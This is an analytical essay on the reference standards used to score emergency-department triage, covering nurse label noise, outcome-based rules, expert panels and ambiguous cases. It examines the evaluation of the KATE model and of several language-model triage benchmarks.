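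Nurses can agree with one another and still be wrong. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.73 among the 87 nurses and 0.78 among the Swiss nurses, which is fairly high given that they were wrong four times in ten. This is partly because alpha gives partial credit when nurses choose nearby levels, and partly because nurses make the same mistakes. For a Swiss case describing a patient with chronic lung disease, breathlessness and fever, only one of 69 nurses gave the official answer, level 1.

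### What a noisy label does to a score

Let *p* be the share of patients for whom a model gives the truly correct level, and *q* the same share for the nurse. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability *pq*. Both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and they then agree only if they chose the same wrong level, which happens with some probability *c*. The model's expected agreement with the nurse's label is therefore:

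agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*c*

Each patient has four possible wrong levels. If errors were spread evenly over them, *c* would be 0.25. But most errors are one level up or down, which leaves two likely wrong answers, so 0.5 is more reasonable.

Suppose a model is right for 76% of patients, a nurse is right for 60%, and their errors are independent. Both are right for 0.76 × 0.60 = 0.456 of patients. If they choose the same wrong level in half of the cases where both are wrong, they share a wrong answer for 0.24 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.048. They therefore agree for 0.504 of patients, and a reader who took the nurse's level as the truth would conclude that the model was wrong for about half of patients, even though it is much more accurate than the nurse.

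| Model | True accuracy | Agreement with the nurse's level |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the nurse, independent errors | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Better than the nurse, independent errors | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Exact copy of the nurse | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The formula does not cover the last row, because a model that copies the nurse also repeats the nurse's errors. The score ranks models correctly when their errors are independent of the nurses' errors, although each extra point of true accuracy adds only 0.4 points of agreement. The ranking fails when one model's errors follow the nurses' errors more closely than another's do, which tends to happen when a model is trained on the levels nurses assigned.

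However, a trained model does not copy the nurses exactly, because it learns from many of them at once. Suppose 60% of nurses give patients like the 57-year-old level 2 and the rest give level 3. A model that picks the most probable level will always answer 2, and if 2 is correct, it will be more accurate than the nurses it learned from. Random mistakes cancel out in this way, but shared ones do not. A model trained on the Swiss nurses' answers would learn to under-triage the patient with lung disease. On 10 of the 30 cases, fewer than half of the 69 nurses were right, so the correct answer would not have won a majority vote.

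Researchers can estimate *q*, the share of patients a nurse labels correctly, by having a second nurse assess some of the same patients. If both nurses are equally accurate and their errors are independent, they should agree on a fraction *q*² + (1 − *q*)²*c* of patients, where *c* is the chance that two wrong labels match. With *c* at 0.5, two nurses who agree on 70% of patients would each be right for about 83%. If the nurses tend to make the same mistakes, this estimate will be too high.

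### Language models scored on recorded levels

Several 2026 evaluations of language models treat the recorded triage level as the correct answer. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) used 2,083 visits from MIMIC-IV-ED to compare eight small open models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, with two commercial models from Anthropic. Without extra training, the best small models matched the recorded level in 53.6% of test visits, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 62.7%. After fine-tuning, meaning further training on other visits and their recorded levels, the best small model reached 66.0%, and the smallest, with a billion parameters, rose from 29.4% to 65.3%.

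About 91% of these visits were level 2 or 3. If the nurses who labeled them were as accurate at each level as the Swiss nurses, 59% of the labels would be correct, and a perfect model would be expected to score 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every fine-tuned small model, in its better version, scored higher. Either the Boston nurses were more accurate than the Swiss ones, which is quite possible since they could see their patients, or the models share some of the Boston nurses' mistakes. The smallest model's jump suggests that fine-tuning mostly taught it how this hospital's nurses divide patients between levels 2 and 3. The best small model's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about 14 test patients, which is weak evidence of better triage. The inputs also included the history from the hospital's discharge note, which a doctor wrote after the nurse had chosen the level.

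Disagreeing with the nurse is stronger evidence of a model's error when the nurse recorded level 1. In the Swiss test, nurses missed more than half of the level 1 cases but almost never gave level 1 to a level 2 case, so a recorded level 1 is probably right. The test set had 33 patients with a recorded level 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified none of them, and a fine-tuned model from the French company Mistral identified eight. Label noise is unlikely to explain these poor results.

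Aljohani and colleagues, who used data on children, cite an earlier study in which nurses gave only 34.1% of children the correct triage level. If that figure held at their hospital, a perfect model's levels would differ from the nurses' for about 66% of the children. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, differed from the nurses on about 52% when it received short case summaries and had no extra training. By this measure, it would look better than a perfect model. Fine-tuning on 117,247 visits with nurses' levels and only 245 handbook cases with official answers reduced the disagreement further. The 353 test visits were also unusually well documented, which Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge makes them easier than routine visits.

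In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, two experienced nurses who did not know the reference levels assessed the same 50 cases as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Their weighted kappas against those levels were 0.833 and 0.838, and the model's was 0.902. The model chose the exact level in 72% of cases, so its high kappa means nearly all its errors were small. The nurses' scores show how closely a competent person can match the labels, which is better than assuming a value for *q*.

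### What happened later in the visit

A label derived from patient outcomes can expose mistakes that all nurses make. The usual reference standards are death within a short time and admission to intensive care (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025, *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*).

The under-triage rate depends heavily on which outcome is used to judge the nurses' labels. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van Wegen et al.*, recalculated results from a Dutch comparison of three triage scales. Nurses using the ESI had given a less urgent level (3 to 5) to 11% of the patients who died in the emergency department, but to 40% of those who went to intensive or coronary care. Mirhaghi adds the over-triage rates to these figures and reports "mistriage" of 30% and 57%. Those sums are misleading because the under-triage rate is a share of the patients with the outcome, while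 the over-triage rate is a share of those without it. With either outcome, the nurses' level matched the outcome for 82% of all patients.

Sax and colleagues wrote rules that a computer can apply to any visit, covering the whole triage scale and not only its urgent end. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses ranked treatments and events in four grades through a modified Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds until they largely agree. Grade 1 covers life-saving measures and similar events within an hour of arrival, such as ventilation, a transfusion or admission to intensive care. Grade 2 covers the same events after the first hour, along with certain drugs. The rules combine the most critical grade a patient reached with the number of resource types used.

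| Nurse's level | Under-triage if | Over-triage if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Fewer than two resources and no grade 1 or 2 event |
| 2 | Any grade 1 event | Fewer than two resources |
| 3 | Any grade 1 or 2 event | Fewer than two resources |
| 4 | More than one resource, any graded event, or admission | No resources |
| 5 | Any resource, any graded event, or admission | Never |

The team reviewed more than 400 records by hand and adjusted the rules as they went. They then gave each of 200 randomly chosen records to two of the eight clinicians, without showing them the computer's result, and found 96% agreement. This is good evidence that the computer applies the rules as the team intended, but weaker evidence that the rules are right, because the reviewers had written them. The remaining disagreements involved pain, long consultations and social problems, which the record captures poorly.

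The rules classed 32.2% of 5,315,176 visits as mistriaged, with 3.3% under-triaged and 28.9% over-triaged. Every case of over-triage in the table involves a patient who used fewer than two types of resource, so the 28.9% mainly measures how often nurses expected more tests and treatment than the patient received. Some of it comes from gaps in the records. The hospitals did not store specialist consultations and simple procedures consistently, so the researchers left them out of the count. A patient who had a radiograph and stitches used two resources under the ESI but only one under these rules, which makes a correct level 3 look like over-triage.

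Sax and colleagues also counted what they call meaningful errors, such as assigning level 2 or 3 to a patient who needed no resources. Meaningful over-triage occurred in 7.0% of visits and meaningful under-triage in 1.1%. The share of mistaken levels is thus 32% or 8%, depending on how large a mismatch must be to count as an error.

The rules are also lenient at the top of the scale. Suppose the 57-year-old has blood tests, a radiograph and intravenous antibiotics, and then goes to an ordinary ward. Level 3 is correct because there was no grade 1 or 2 event. Levels 1 and 2 are also correct because the patient used more than one resource. If a model gave level 1 to everyone who was likely to need two resources, the rules would never count it as over-triage for the patients who did need them.

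If the rules are right, a perfect model would assign a less urgent level than the nurse in 28.9% of visits. An evaluation that treated the nurse's recorded level as correct would count all of these as under-triage.

### A sound decision that looks wrong

In a note to their results, Sax and colleagues state their main assumption, that exact resource and critical care needs were known at triage, although nobody at the desk knows them at that point. Almost half of the level 3 patients who should have been level 2 because of a drug they were given had received concentrated glucose, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. Just over half of those patients were taking insulin or similar medicines, so a nurse might have foreseen the problem in some of them. In others, blood sugar may have been normal at triage and fallen during a long wait.

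Ten patients might arrive with the same age, vital signs and chest pain. One will have a heart attack within hours, but nothing at triage shows which. The nurse gives all ten level 2, as the ESI advises for a high-risk situation. If the reference standard is whether the heart attack happened, the nurse is right once and over-triages nine times, while a nurse who gave all ten level 3 would be right nine times.

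If delay is dangerous enough, the policy with the higher accuracy is the worse one. Let *U* be the harm of making a patient with a heart attack wait, and *O* the harm of giving a bed early to someone who didn't need it. The average harm per patient is 0.9 × *O* for level 2 and 0.1 × *U* for level 3. Level 2 is therefore the better choice whenever *U* is more than nine times *O*, but accuracy doesn't measure either harm.

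The rules of Sax and colleagues reduce this problem but do not remove it. Most patients with chest pain have several kinds of test, so they count as correctly triaged at level 2. But a patient with a sudden, severe headache may have a bleed in the brain, and a nurse can reasonably choose level 2. If a scan is normal and the patient goes home with tablets, the visit counts as over-triage because it used only one resource.

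Outcomes are much better for testing triage levels across many patients than for judging one patient's label. Researchers can check whether about one in ten patients with this kind of chest pain had a heart attack, and whether serious events become rarer as the levels become less urgent. Neither check requires the nurse to have known what would happen to a particular patient.

### When the level changes the outcome

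The triage level also affects the care patients receive, and so can affect the outcomes used to judge whether the level was correct. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) applied the same rules to 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions. For patients with a tear in the wall of the aorta, doctors ordered a chest scan after 46.1 minutes if the patient was under-triaged and 37.2 minutes if correctly triaged. They first ordered a beta-blocker, which lowers the strain on the artery, after 48.3 and 30.7 minutes respectively. For a major type of heart attack, the differences were under a minute, probably because nurses in these departments follow a protocol to give these patients a rapid electrocardiogram whatever their triage level.

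These are associations, and under-triaged patients may have had vaguer symptoms that would slow down any doctor. The researchers adjusted for vital signs and for whether the patient complained of chest pain, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. If the level does cause part of the delay, it can distort an outcome-derived label in two ways. If staff treat a level 2 patient quickly, the patient may never deteriorate, and the nurse's choice then looks like over-triage. Doctors may also order more tests because the level is urgent, which raises the resource count and makes the nurse's choice look correct even if the patient didn't need the extra tests.

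A third problem is that the level counted as correct for heart attack patients can depend on how quickly the hospital treats them. Under the rules, a level 2 patient who reaches the catheter laboratory (where doctors reopen blocked arteries) within an hour has had a grade 1 event and counts as under-triaged. If the same patient gets there after 70 minutes, the event is grade 2 and the nurse's level 2 counts as correct. The researchers recognized the circularity and did not use length of stay as an outcome for these patients.

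The group also reviewed 50 records by hand, without knowing the computer's labels. They agreed with more than 95% of the labels for correct triage and under-triage, but with fewer than half of those for over-triage. Many of the patients whose labels they disputed had correctly received level 1, then left for a procedure or another hospital before getting a critical treatment in the department. The group excluded all visits labelled as over-triage. Very few patients in this special population were over-triaged, so the result doesn't apply directly to the 28.9%, but it is a reason to treat that figure with caution.

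### Experts who read the triage record

A panel can apply the scale's own rules to what staff knew at triage, without learning how the visit ended. KATE's developers tested it against such a panel. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, a 2026 study from Hong Kong, describes its panel in detail. Two senior nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience each read 236 cases without seeing the original triage category or any later tests, diagnoses or treatments. A third senior nurse settled their disagreements. The first two had a weighted kappa of 0.887, which is high agreement but still allows for a number of one-level differences.

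The panel put 46 patients in the two most urgent categories of Hong Kong's five-level scale. Only 13 patients later had the most severe course, which the study defined by events such as death, emergency surgery or very abnormal vital signs. Most of the panel's urgent decisions would count as over-triage if only those 13 patients were considered urgent, although the panel followed the guideline.

The study scored the same predictions by both standards, which shows how much the choice can matter. A language model matched the panel's exact category in 54% of cases on its own, and in 80% when it could also look up guideline sections and similar past visits. When the question was only whether the patient needed substantial treatment or admission, the two versions were right for 83% and 89% of patients, so the gap between them shrank from 26 points to 6. Much of the narrowing is due to the coarser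 question, but the past visits also included the triage levels that local nurses had assigned. A model that reads them can pick up local habits, which the panel may share.

The correct label can also come from an expert who knows how the visit ended. In *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, physicians at a Brazilian hospital entered a second ESI level at the end of each visit, when they knew which resources the patient had used and whether the patient was going home. The two levels differed for 16,426 of 96,071 visits (17%), counting only moves between high (levels 1 and 2), moderate (3) and low (4 and 5). The researchers defended the physicians' level by showing that it tracked admissions and critical outcomes. But the physicians already knew much of this when they chose the level, so the check is partly circular.

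Adding experts helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose three experts make independent errors. If each is right for 80% of patients, at least two are right for 90%. If each is right for 60%, at least two are right for 65%. If all the nurses had learned to give level 2 to the breathless patient with lung disease, they would agree on the wrong answer no matter how many voted. A panel that reads only the form cannot correct for what the form omits. It would probably give the 57-year-old with mild vital signs level 3, and count the nurse who heard about the confusion as wrong.

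### Cases on which experts disagree

Some patients do not have one correct triage level. Researchers often remove these cases or settle them by majority vote, and both choices affect the score. Suppose experts agree on 70 of 100 cases. A model is right on 90% of those and matches the majority answer on half of the other 30. Its accuracy is 78% on all cases, or 90% if the researchers remove the 30 cases where experts disagreed.

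*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps these cases and scores them separately. It tests whether a language model recognises how urgently a person needs care from what that person has written or from a short case description. The four possible answers are to stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Twenty emergency physicians rated 675 cases, with five working independently on each. They could choose one answer or a boundary between two neighbouring answers, or vote to remove the case. The researchers removed the 8 cases that at least three of the five physicians voted to remove.

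Of the 667 cases left, the physicians largely agreed on 450, with an alpha of 0.863. On the other 217, alpha was 0.041, hardly better than chance. The gap is this wide partly because the researchers sorted the cases by how far apart the ratings were. About a third of the cases went into the ambiguous group, even though trained specialists had read the same text under the same definitions.

The benchmark adds 247 cases whose answers the researchers carried over from the original datasets, for a total of 914. The physicians did not rate these cases, so nobody knows how many are ambiguous. The main accuracy figure uses only the 527 cases with one agreed answer, or 58% of the total. On these, 12 language models chose the right answer between 53% and 85% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. The same models under-triaged more often when they wrote an ordinary reply to the person instead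 of choosing a category, with Claude Opus 4.7's rate rising from 7% to 26%.

On the ambiguous cases, Linzmayer and colleagues compared the spread of each model's answers over five attempts with the spread of the physicians' ratings. No model came close to matching the physicians' spread, and most gave more uniform answers than the physicians did. For triage, the same method would mean keeping every expert's rating. If three of five experts choose level 2 and two choose level 3, a model that answers 2 will match a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time, and no single answer can do better. A model that gives level 2 a probability of 0.6 and level 3 a probability of 0.4 accurately represents the split among the experts.

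AcuityBench's scores do not transfer to the triage desk, where everyone has already come to the hospital and a nurse has measured vital signs. Its share of ambiguous cases may not transfer either. Of 362 messages from an online medical forum, 133 were ambiguous, probably partly because information was missing. A triage panel could measure its own share of ambiguous cases by letting members choose a boundary between two levels.

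### How a model inherits biased labels

If nurses triage some groups of patients less accurately than others, a model trained on the levels they assign will tend to do the same. Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage and a 4.6% higher risk of over-triage than White patients, after adjusting for age, sex, vital signs, other illnesses and the hospital. Black men had a 41% higher risk of under-triage than White women. Patients from poorer neighbourhoods had slightly higher risks of both errors. Patients over 80 had a third lower risk of under-triage than those under 30.

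Symptoms missing from the record could differ between groups, so the gaps do not prove that nurses judged identical patients differently. The gaps could also be larger than they look, because the rules infer need from the care that patients received. If doctors order fewer tests for Black patients than for other patients with the same illness, some under-triaged Black patients will appear correctly triaged, and some correctly triaged ones will appear over-triaged.

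The results also depend on the setting. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, a 2026 study of 74,564 visits for behavioural health, found under-triage in 8.3% of visits by Black children and 8.5% of visits by White children. The rate differed more by language, at 10.4% for families who preferred Spanish and 8.3% for those who preferred English. In the adult Californian data, however, patients whose first language was not English had a slightly lower risk of under-triage than English speakers. The rules in the children's study classed only 34.4% of visits as correctly triaged. If such rules count tests and treatments, a suicidal teenager who needs constant watching but no laboratory work will look over-triaged.

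A model trained to imitate nurses' labels can also learn racial differences in their errors. Suppose nurses wrongly give level 3 to 100 of every 1,000 White patients who need level 2, and to about 119 of every 1,000 such Black patients. A model with race among its inputs can learn this difference directly. Removing race may not prevent this, because the patient's neighbourhood or the wording of the complaint may reveal it. If the remaining inputs contained no information about race, the model would give patients with the same inputs the same level, but it would still have learned that level from a mixture of correct and mistaken labels.

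Testing a model against the same nurses' labels then favors one that repeats their bias. A model that gave all 2,000 patients level 2 would be correct every time, yet the test would record 219 errors, all over-triage, and more of them for Black patients than for White patients. A model that copied the nurses' choices exactly would have no recorded errors in either group. Comparing error rates between groups, a common fairness check, would therefore wrongly suggest that only the first model was biased.

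The same thing happens with mistakes unrelated to race. In the Californian data, the risk of under-triage was 30% higher for patients who took insulin or similar drugs and about 37% higher for those who had recently been in intensive care. These facts are usually on file when the patient arrives, but a model trained on nurses' levels would learn to give them too little weight, as the nurses did.

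One remedy is to learn from the better nurses. In *Triage Judgments in the Emergency Department*, a study of hospitals for US veterans, Chan and Gruber (2019) argue that technology has usually imitated average human decisions and must imitate good ones to improve outcomes. But identifying the good nurses requires a standard other than the triage levels they assign. If researchers use patient outcomes as that standard, the problems of outcome-derived labels return, namely hindsight and the effect of the assigned level on later care.

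## A model trained on nurses' labels and tested against experts

KATE's developers trained it mainly on triage levels that nurses had recorded, and tested it against levels that three experts agreed on after reading the triage records. Ivanov and colleagues published the work as a preprint in 2020 and, with some changes, in the *Journal of Emergency Nursing* in 2021. Mednition, the Californian company that develops KATE, paid for the study.

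### Building the model

The study drew 166,175 triage records, dated February 2015 to November 2016, from two urban hospitals: a community emergency department in the western United States with 65,000 visits a year and a major trauma centre in the Midwest with about 110,000. The team dropped 19,123 records because the patient was under one year old or the record was missing a triage level, a reason for the visit, or at least four vital signs. That left 147,052 visits. The rule on vital signs probably removed some of the sickest patients.

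Much of the information was free text, about 83 words per visit. Software split the text into sentences and words, tagged the parts of speech and picked out noun phrases. It then looked up every combination of the words in each phrase in the Unified Medical Language System, a US government collection of medical vocabularies that gives each concept a code. These codes became inputs to the model. If the nurse's note on the coughing 57-year-old read "cough for 3 days, denies chest pain", KATE would receive "cough", "denies chest pain" and the duration category "days". Two reviewers checked the 9,506 terms the software had extracted from 800 random records and found an accuracy of 98.5%.

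The team also designed its own inputs, including the number of vital signs in a risky range, the number missing, and flags for the high-risk presentations that the ESI handbook lists for levels 1 and 2. It trained the model with XGBoost, as in the Maltese study. The model used 7,679 of the 26,332 candidate inputs, and the inputs the team designed accounted for 46% of the total "gain", a measure of how much the inputs improved the model's fit.

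Ivanov and colleagues state that they used information available at triage and left out later laboratory results, later vital signs, diagnoses and dispositions. This excludes the worst leaks, but the statement gives no storage times, so some inputs could still have been recorded after triage. The patient histories included medicines, which staff in Boston sometimes listed hours after arrival. The extracted terms also included treatments given at triage (370 terms in the 800 records), and a nurse who starts treatment then has already formed a view of how urgent the case is. The journal version also lists the Morse fall scale among the inputs. That scale asks whether the patient has an intravenous line, so a score filled in after triage could show that treatment had begun.

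Any late entry in the records would bias the test towards KATE. The expert reviewers worked from the same records as the model, so both would have information that the nurse never had.

### Correcting 19,652 labels

The team had clinicians correct some of the nurses' levels before the final training. To find likely mistakes, they used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the visits into five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four. One or more clinicians then reviewed each of 19,652 records on which the prediction differed from the nurse's level, using the ESI handbook to settle disagreements. They kept the nurse's level for 7,970 records and changed it for 11,682, or 59%. The reviewers are three experts in the preprint, but seven clinicians who did not know the nurse's level in the journal version.

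The team chose these records because they were suspect, so the 59% is not the nurses' error rate. When the prediction of a model trained on thousands of other visits differs from a nurse's label, the nurse is more likely than usual to be wrong. On the gold set, which was a random sample, the experts disagreed with the nurses 40% of the time. The clinicians could also choose a third level, so KATE's first prediction was not necessarily right in 59% of the reviewed records.

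If nurses were wrong on 40% of all 147,052 visits, about 37% of the unreviewed labels, or roughly 47,000, were also wrong by the experts' standard. The reviewers probably did not see every disagreement between KATE and the nurses. They reviewed only 13% of the visits, so if they had seen every disagreement, KATE would have matched the nurses on the other 87%, which would be remarkably high agreement. The best fine-tuned model on the Boston data matched nurses on 66% of visits. The review also could not catch a mistake that KATE had learned from the nurses and repeated, because the model and the nurse agreed on those visits.

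Clinicians moved 7,022 of the changed records to a more urgent level and 4,660 to a less urgent one. About two thirds of the changes were from level 3 to level 2 (4,991 patients) or from level 4 to level 5 (2,705 patients).

To measure the effect, the team scored KATE on the gold set with and without the corrected labels. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 75.9%, or 35 more correct answers among 729 visits. Ivanov and colleagues report this as a 6.75% improvement, which is the relative gain. Nearly all of the gain was at levels 2 and 5, the levels to which the clinicians had most often moved patients. KATE got 17 more right at level 2 and 15 more at level 5, but only one more at level 3 and none at level 4.

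### The gold set

For the test, the team drew 800 visits at random and hid the hospital's triage levels. Two emergency physicians and a nurse with a doctorate and a national reputation in triage each assigned a level from the triage information alone. A level counted as correct if all three chose it. Otherwise, they discussed the case, consulted the ESI handbook, and either agreed on a level or removed the record.

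They removed 71 records. Of these, 31 had too little information, the experts could not agree on 19, and the other 21 had conflicting, impossible or missing entries. These removals cannot explain KATE's lead over the nurses. KATE was right on 553 of the 729 remaining records and the nurses on 436. Even if the nurses had been right on all 71 removed records and KATE on none, KATE would still have led by 553 to 507.

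The sample was random, so the overall accuracy is an estimate for ordinary visits to these two hospitals, unlike a score on written practice cases.

### The results

In the table, "clinicians" is the average of the three experts, using the level each one chose before the discussion.

| Measure | Records | KATE | Nurses | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all levels | 729 | 75.9% | 59.8% | 75.3% |
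| Accuracy, level 1 | 5 | 60.0% | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| Accuracy, level 2 | 145 | 80.0% | 41.4% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy, level 3 | 277 | 82.7% | 76.9% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy, level 4 | 210 | 75.7% | 67.6% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy, level 5 | 92 | 50.0% | 22.8% | 50.9% |
| Under-triage, all levels | 729 | 9.7% | 19.8% | 11.8% |
| Over-triage, all levels | 729 | 14.4% | 20.4% | 12.9% |

The abstract describes KATE's accuracy as 26.9% higher than the nurses'. This is a relative increase, and the absolute difference is 16 percentage points, or 117 visits. Almost half of those visits (56) were at level 2. The journal version gives KATE's accuracy as 75.7% in some places and 75.9% in others, a discrepancy of one visit.

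Ivanov and colleagues also report that KATE was 93.2% better than the nurses on the "boundary" between levels 2 and 3, with 80% accuracy against 41.4%. These accuracies cover only the 145 records that the experts placed at level 2. They leave out errors in the other direction, where level 3 patients were rated as more urgent. KATE made this error for 6.9% of level 3 patients and the nurses for 7.9%. Across the 422 patients at both levels, KATE put 89% on the correct side of the boundary and the nurses 75%. The 14-point lead is still large, but it is not a near doubling.

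The AUC figures, 0.849 for KATE and 0.749 for the nurses, add nothing to the accuracies. Each is a "micro-average", which pools five yes-or-no questions per patient, one for each level. If a rater gives one level per patient and is right for a share *a* of them, the result is:

AUC = (1 + *a* − (1 − *a*)/4) / 2

This gives 0.849 when *a* is 0.759 and 0.749 when *a* is 0.598. The team evidently scored KATE, like the nurses, on the single level it chose, without using the model's probabilities.

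### Experts on both sides of the test

According to the journal version, the team chose the three gold-set experts from among the clinicians who had relabelled the training records. KATE could therefore learn how this group reads the ESI handbook and then be scored against labels from the same people. In the gold set, the experts assigned level 2 to 145 patients and level 5 to 92, whereas the nurses assigned them to 88 and 36. The relabelling also shifted the training data towards these two levels.

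Ivanov and colleagues used experts at both stages because nurses were wrong about 40% of the time, so nurses' labels could not show whether a model was right. They combined nurses and physicians for a wider range of expertise, and trained the physicians in the ESI. A second panel would still have been needed to separate the people who shaped the model from those who judged it. This overlap can explain only part of KATE's lead, though. Before any relabelling, KATE was correct on 518 visits and the nurses on 436. At most 35 visits of its eventual 117-visit lead came from the corrected labels, and some of those 35 must reflect real mistakes that the clinicians fixed. KATE's early lead also fits the idea that a model trained on many nurses' labels averages out their random errors.

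The comparison with single clinicians has a different fault, which works against KATE. Each clinician helped set the consensus, so whenever all three agreed, all three were correct by definition. No clinician could therefore score below the share of unanimous records. The lowest score was 71.5%, so the experts initially disagreed on at least 28% of the records they kept. A clinician from outside the panel would probably have scored lower than these three. A cleaner method would score each clinician against the other two, and KATE against the same pair.

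It is hard to say whether KATE equals an expert. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of any of the three clinicians (the p-values were 0.40, 0.63 and 0.06), but a gap of a few points could easily go undetected in a sample of 729. The average also hides a difference between the hospitals. At the community hospital, KATE scored 79.9% and the clinicians scored between 71.9% and 74.5%. At the trauma centre, KATE scored 71.7%, while two of the clinicians scored about 81%.

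### The handbook as input and as judge

The ESI handbook supplied the flags for high-risk presentations among KATE's inputs, and the experts used it to settle disagreements in both the training data and the gold set. The test therefore measures how well KATE and the nurses follow the handbook. The journal version makes this clear in one place, where it describes KATE as more accurate "on the basis of the criteria set forward" in the handbook. Following the handbook is a fair aim for a model meant to apply the ESI, and the team reports that its engineered inputs improved the predictions, but the test doesn't show that patients would be better off.

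The effect is easiest to see in the high-risk presentations, which the team scored separately.

| Presentation | Records | KATE correct | Nurses correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly fast heart rate | 35 | 34 | 13 |
| Altered level of consciousness | 25 | 21 | 9 |
| Signs of body-wide inflammation | 24 | 18 | 10 |
| Low blood pressure | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Recent seizure | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 6 | 6 | 5 |

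Some of these gaps are probably serious nursing errors. A recent seizure is a clear reason to consider level 2, yet nurses gave the experts' level to one such patient in eight. The fast heart rates are less clear, because a nurse may have a good reason not to raise the level, such as a pulse that settles once the patient sits down, and someone reading the form sees only the recorded rate. Ivanov and colleagues say that each presentation needs a larger sample before anyone can fully assess KATE on it.

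### Reading the form without the patient

Like KATE, the experts had only the nurse's notes, so they missed anything the nurse perceived but did not type, and this could count against the nurse. Ivanov and colleagues treat the loss mainly as an advantage. They list "contextual aspects" of triage as unavailable in a retrospective study and argue that a model is unaffected by crowding, noise and interruptions, but context also includes what the nurse sees, such as whether the patient looks well or grey.

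KATE's lead would disappear if the nurses were right and the panel wrong in 59 of the 293 cases counted as nurses' errors, a fifth of the total. This assumes that KATE agreed with the panel in those cases, so that correcting each one would add one to the nurses' score and take one from KATE's. The study alone doesn't provide enough evidence to rule this out.

The hospital admissions make it less likely that the nurses had usually seen a good reason not to choose level 2. If they had, the patients whom the panel moved up should have been admitted about as rarely as other level 3 patients. Ivanov and colleagues report how the visits in the gold set ended, which the panel did not know. Of the 86 patients who were later admitted, the nurses had given level 1 or 2 to 31, the experts to 53 and KATE to 52. Of the 613 who were discharged, the nurses had put 51 in the urgent group and the experts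 89. On balance, the experts made 60 more patients urgent than the nurses did, and 22 of the 60 (37%) were admitted, compared with 15% of all the patients whom the nurses had put at level 3. The numbers are small, and the team argues that admission is a poor guide to urgency, but this is the only check in the study that does not depend on the experts or the handbook.

The claim that KATE "mitigates the racial and social biases" in triage has less support. The team left ethnicity, socioeconomic status and geography out of the inputs, partly because it sees no clinical basis for weighting them. But the study gives no results by race, and most of the training labels still came straight from nurses.

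### Two hospitals, one period

The gold set is a random sample of the same 147,052 visits, so KATE was trained and tested on the same hospitals, staff and months. The team kept the gold-set labels out of training, but it sampled visits rather than patients, so a frequent visitor could appear in both sets. Ivanov and colleagues concede that another group of nurses might have performed differently. They also argue that learning the triage level directly is more "hospital-independent" than converting predicted outcomes into levels with chosen thresholds. They could have tested this claim by training on one of their hospitals and testing on the other. KATE's performance dropped from 80% to 72% between two hospitals that it had trained on, which suggests that it could differ again at a third, especially now that the ESI has moved to version 5.

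The gold set had only five patients at level 1, the most urgent level, so it provides very little evidence about accuracy there. KATE identified three of them and the nurses none, and the 95% confidence interval for KATE runs from 20% to 100%. The small count matters more than it would at level 4 because an error at level 1 could kill someone.

Children are the other weak point, particularly the 14 whom the experts placed at level 2. KATE and the nurses were each right on 4 of these, while the three clinicians were right on 8, 10 and 12. Across all 167 children in the gold set, KATE was right on 67%, compared with 54% for the nurses and between 60% and 72% for the clinicians. The team names critically ill children as a subject for further work.

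Mednition employed some of the authors and had contracts with all but one of the rest. It had also applied for a provisional patent. Lisa Wolf, the second author, directs research at the Emergency Nurses Association, which owns both the ESI and the journal that published the article. According to the association's *ENA’s Triage Offerings*, it has partnered with Mednition on research and on KATE. Ivanov and colleagues disclosed the funding and the contracts, and they present the checking of the gold set by trained clinicians as grounds for confidence. The clinicians worked independently of one another at first, but they were not independent of the company. The records contain protected health information and are not public, so outsiders cannot rescore them.

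### Evaluations since 2021

No one without ties to Mednition seems to have published an evaluation of KATE's triage levels at hospitals outside its training data. The later evidence comes from the developer's partners and customers.

Wolf and a Mednition analyst, Angelique Russell, examined more than 9,600 records of older patients with a heart attack or heart failure. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *ENA Study* (2023), they calculated triage levels with KATE alongside the nurses' own and found that more accurate triage was associated with better compliance with the Core Measures, a set of standards used to evaluate hospitals. The study used KATE's levels to help judge the nurses, so it doesn't test KATE. The association is some evidence that KATE's levels are meaningful, but patients with an obvious heart attack would produce the same pattern because they are easy to triage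 and to treat promptly.

Hospitals now use KATE, which compares its own level with the nurse's and alerts the nurse when they differ. UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts began using it in February 2023 and has extended it to five more emergency departments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*. The Worcester Business Journal reports that UMass Memorial's accuracy was 55% before the hospital introduced KATE and updated its ESI, and has risen since, though the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign* reports that Inspira Health's under-triage rate before it adopted KATE was 23.2% across all visits and 51.1% for high-risk presentations. Those rates are close to the 19.8% overall and 57.9% at level 2 that the gold-set experts found among the nurses they checked.

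The meaning of a rise in accuracy depends on how the correct triage level is determined. If KATE's predictions are used as the correct levels, measured accuracy rises every time a nurse accepts an alert, even when the alert is wrong.

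## Comparing the model with the nurse on equal terms

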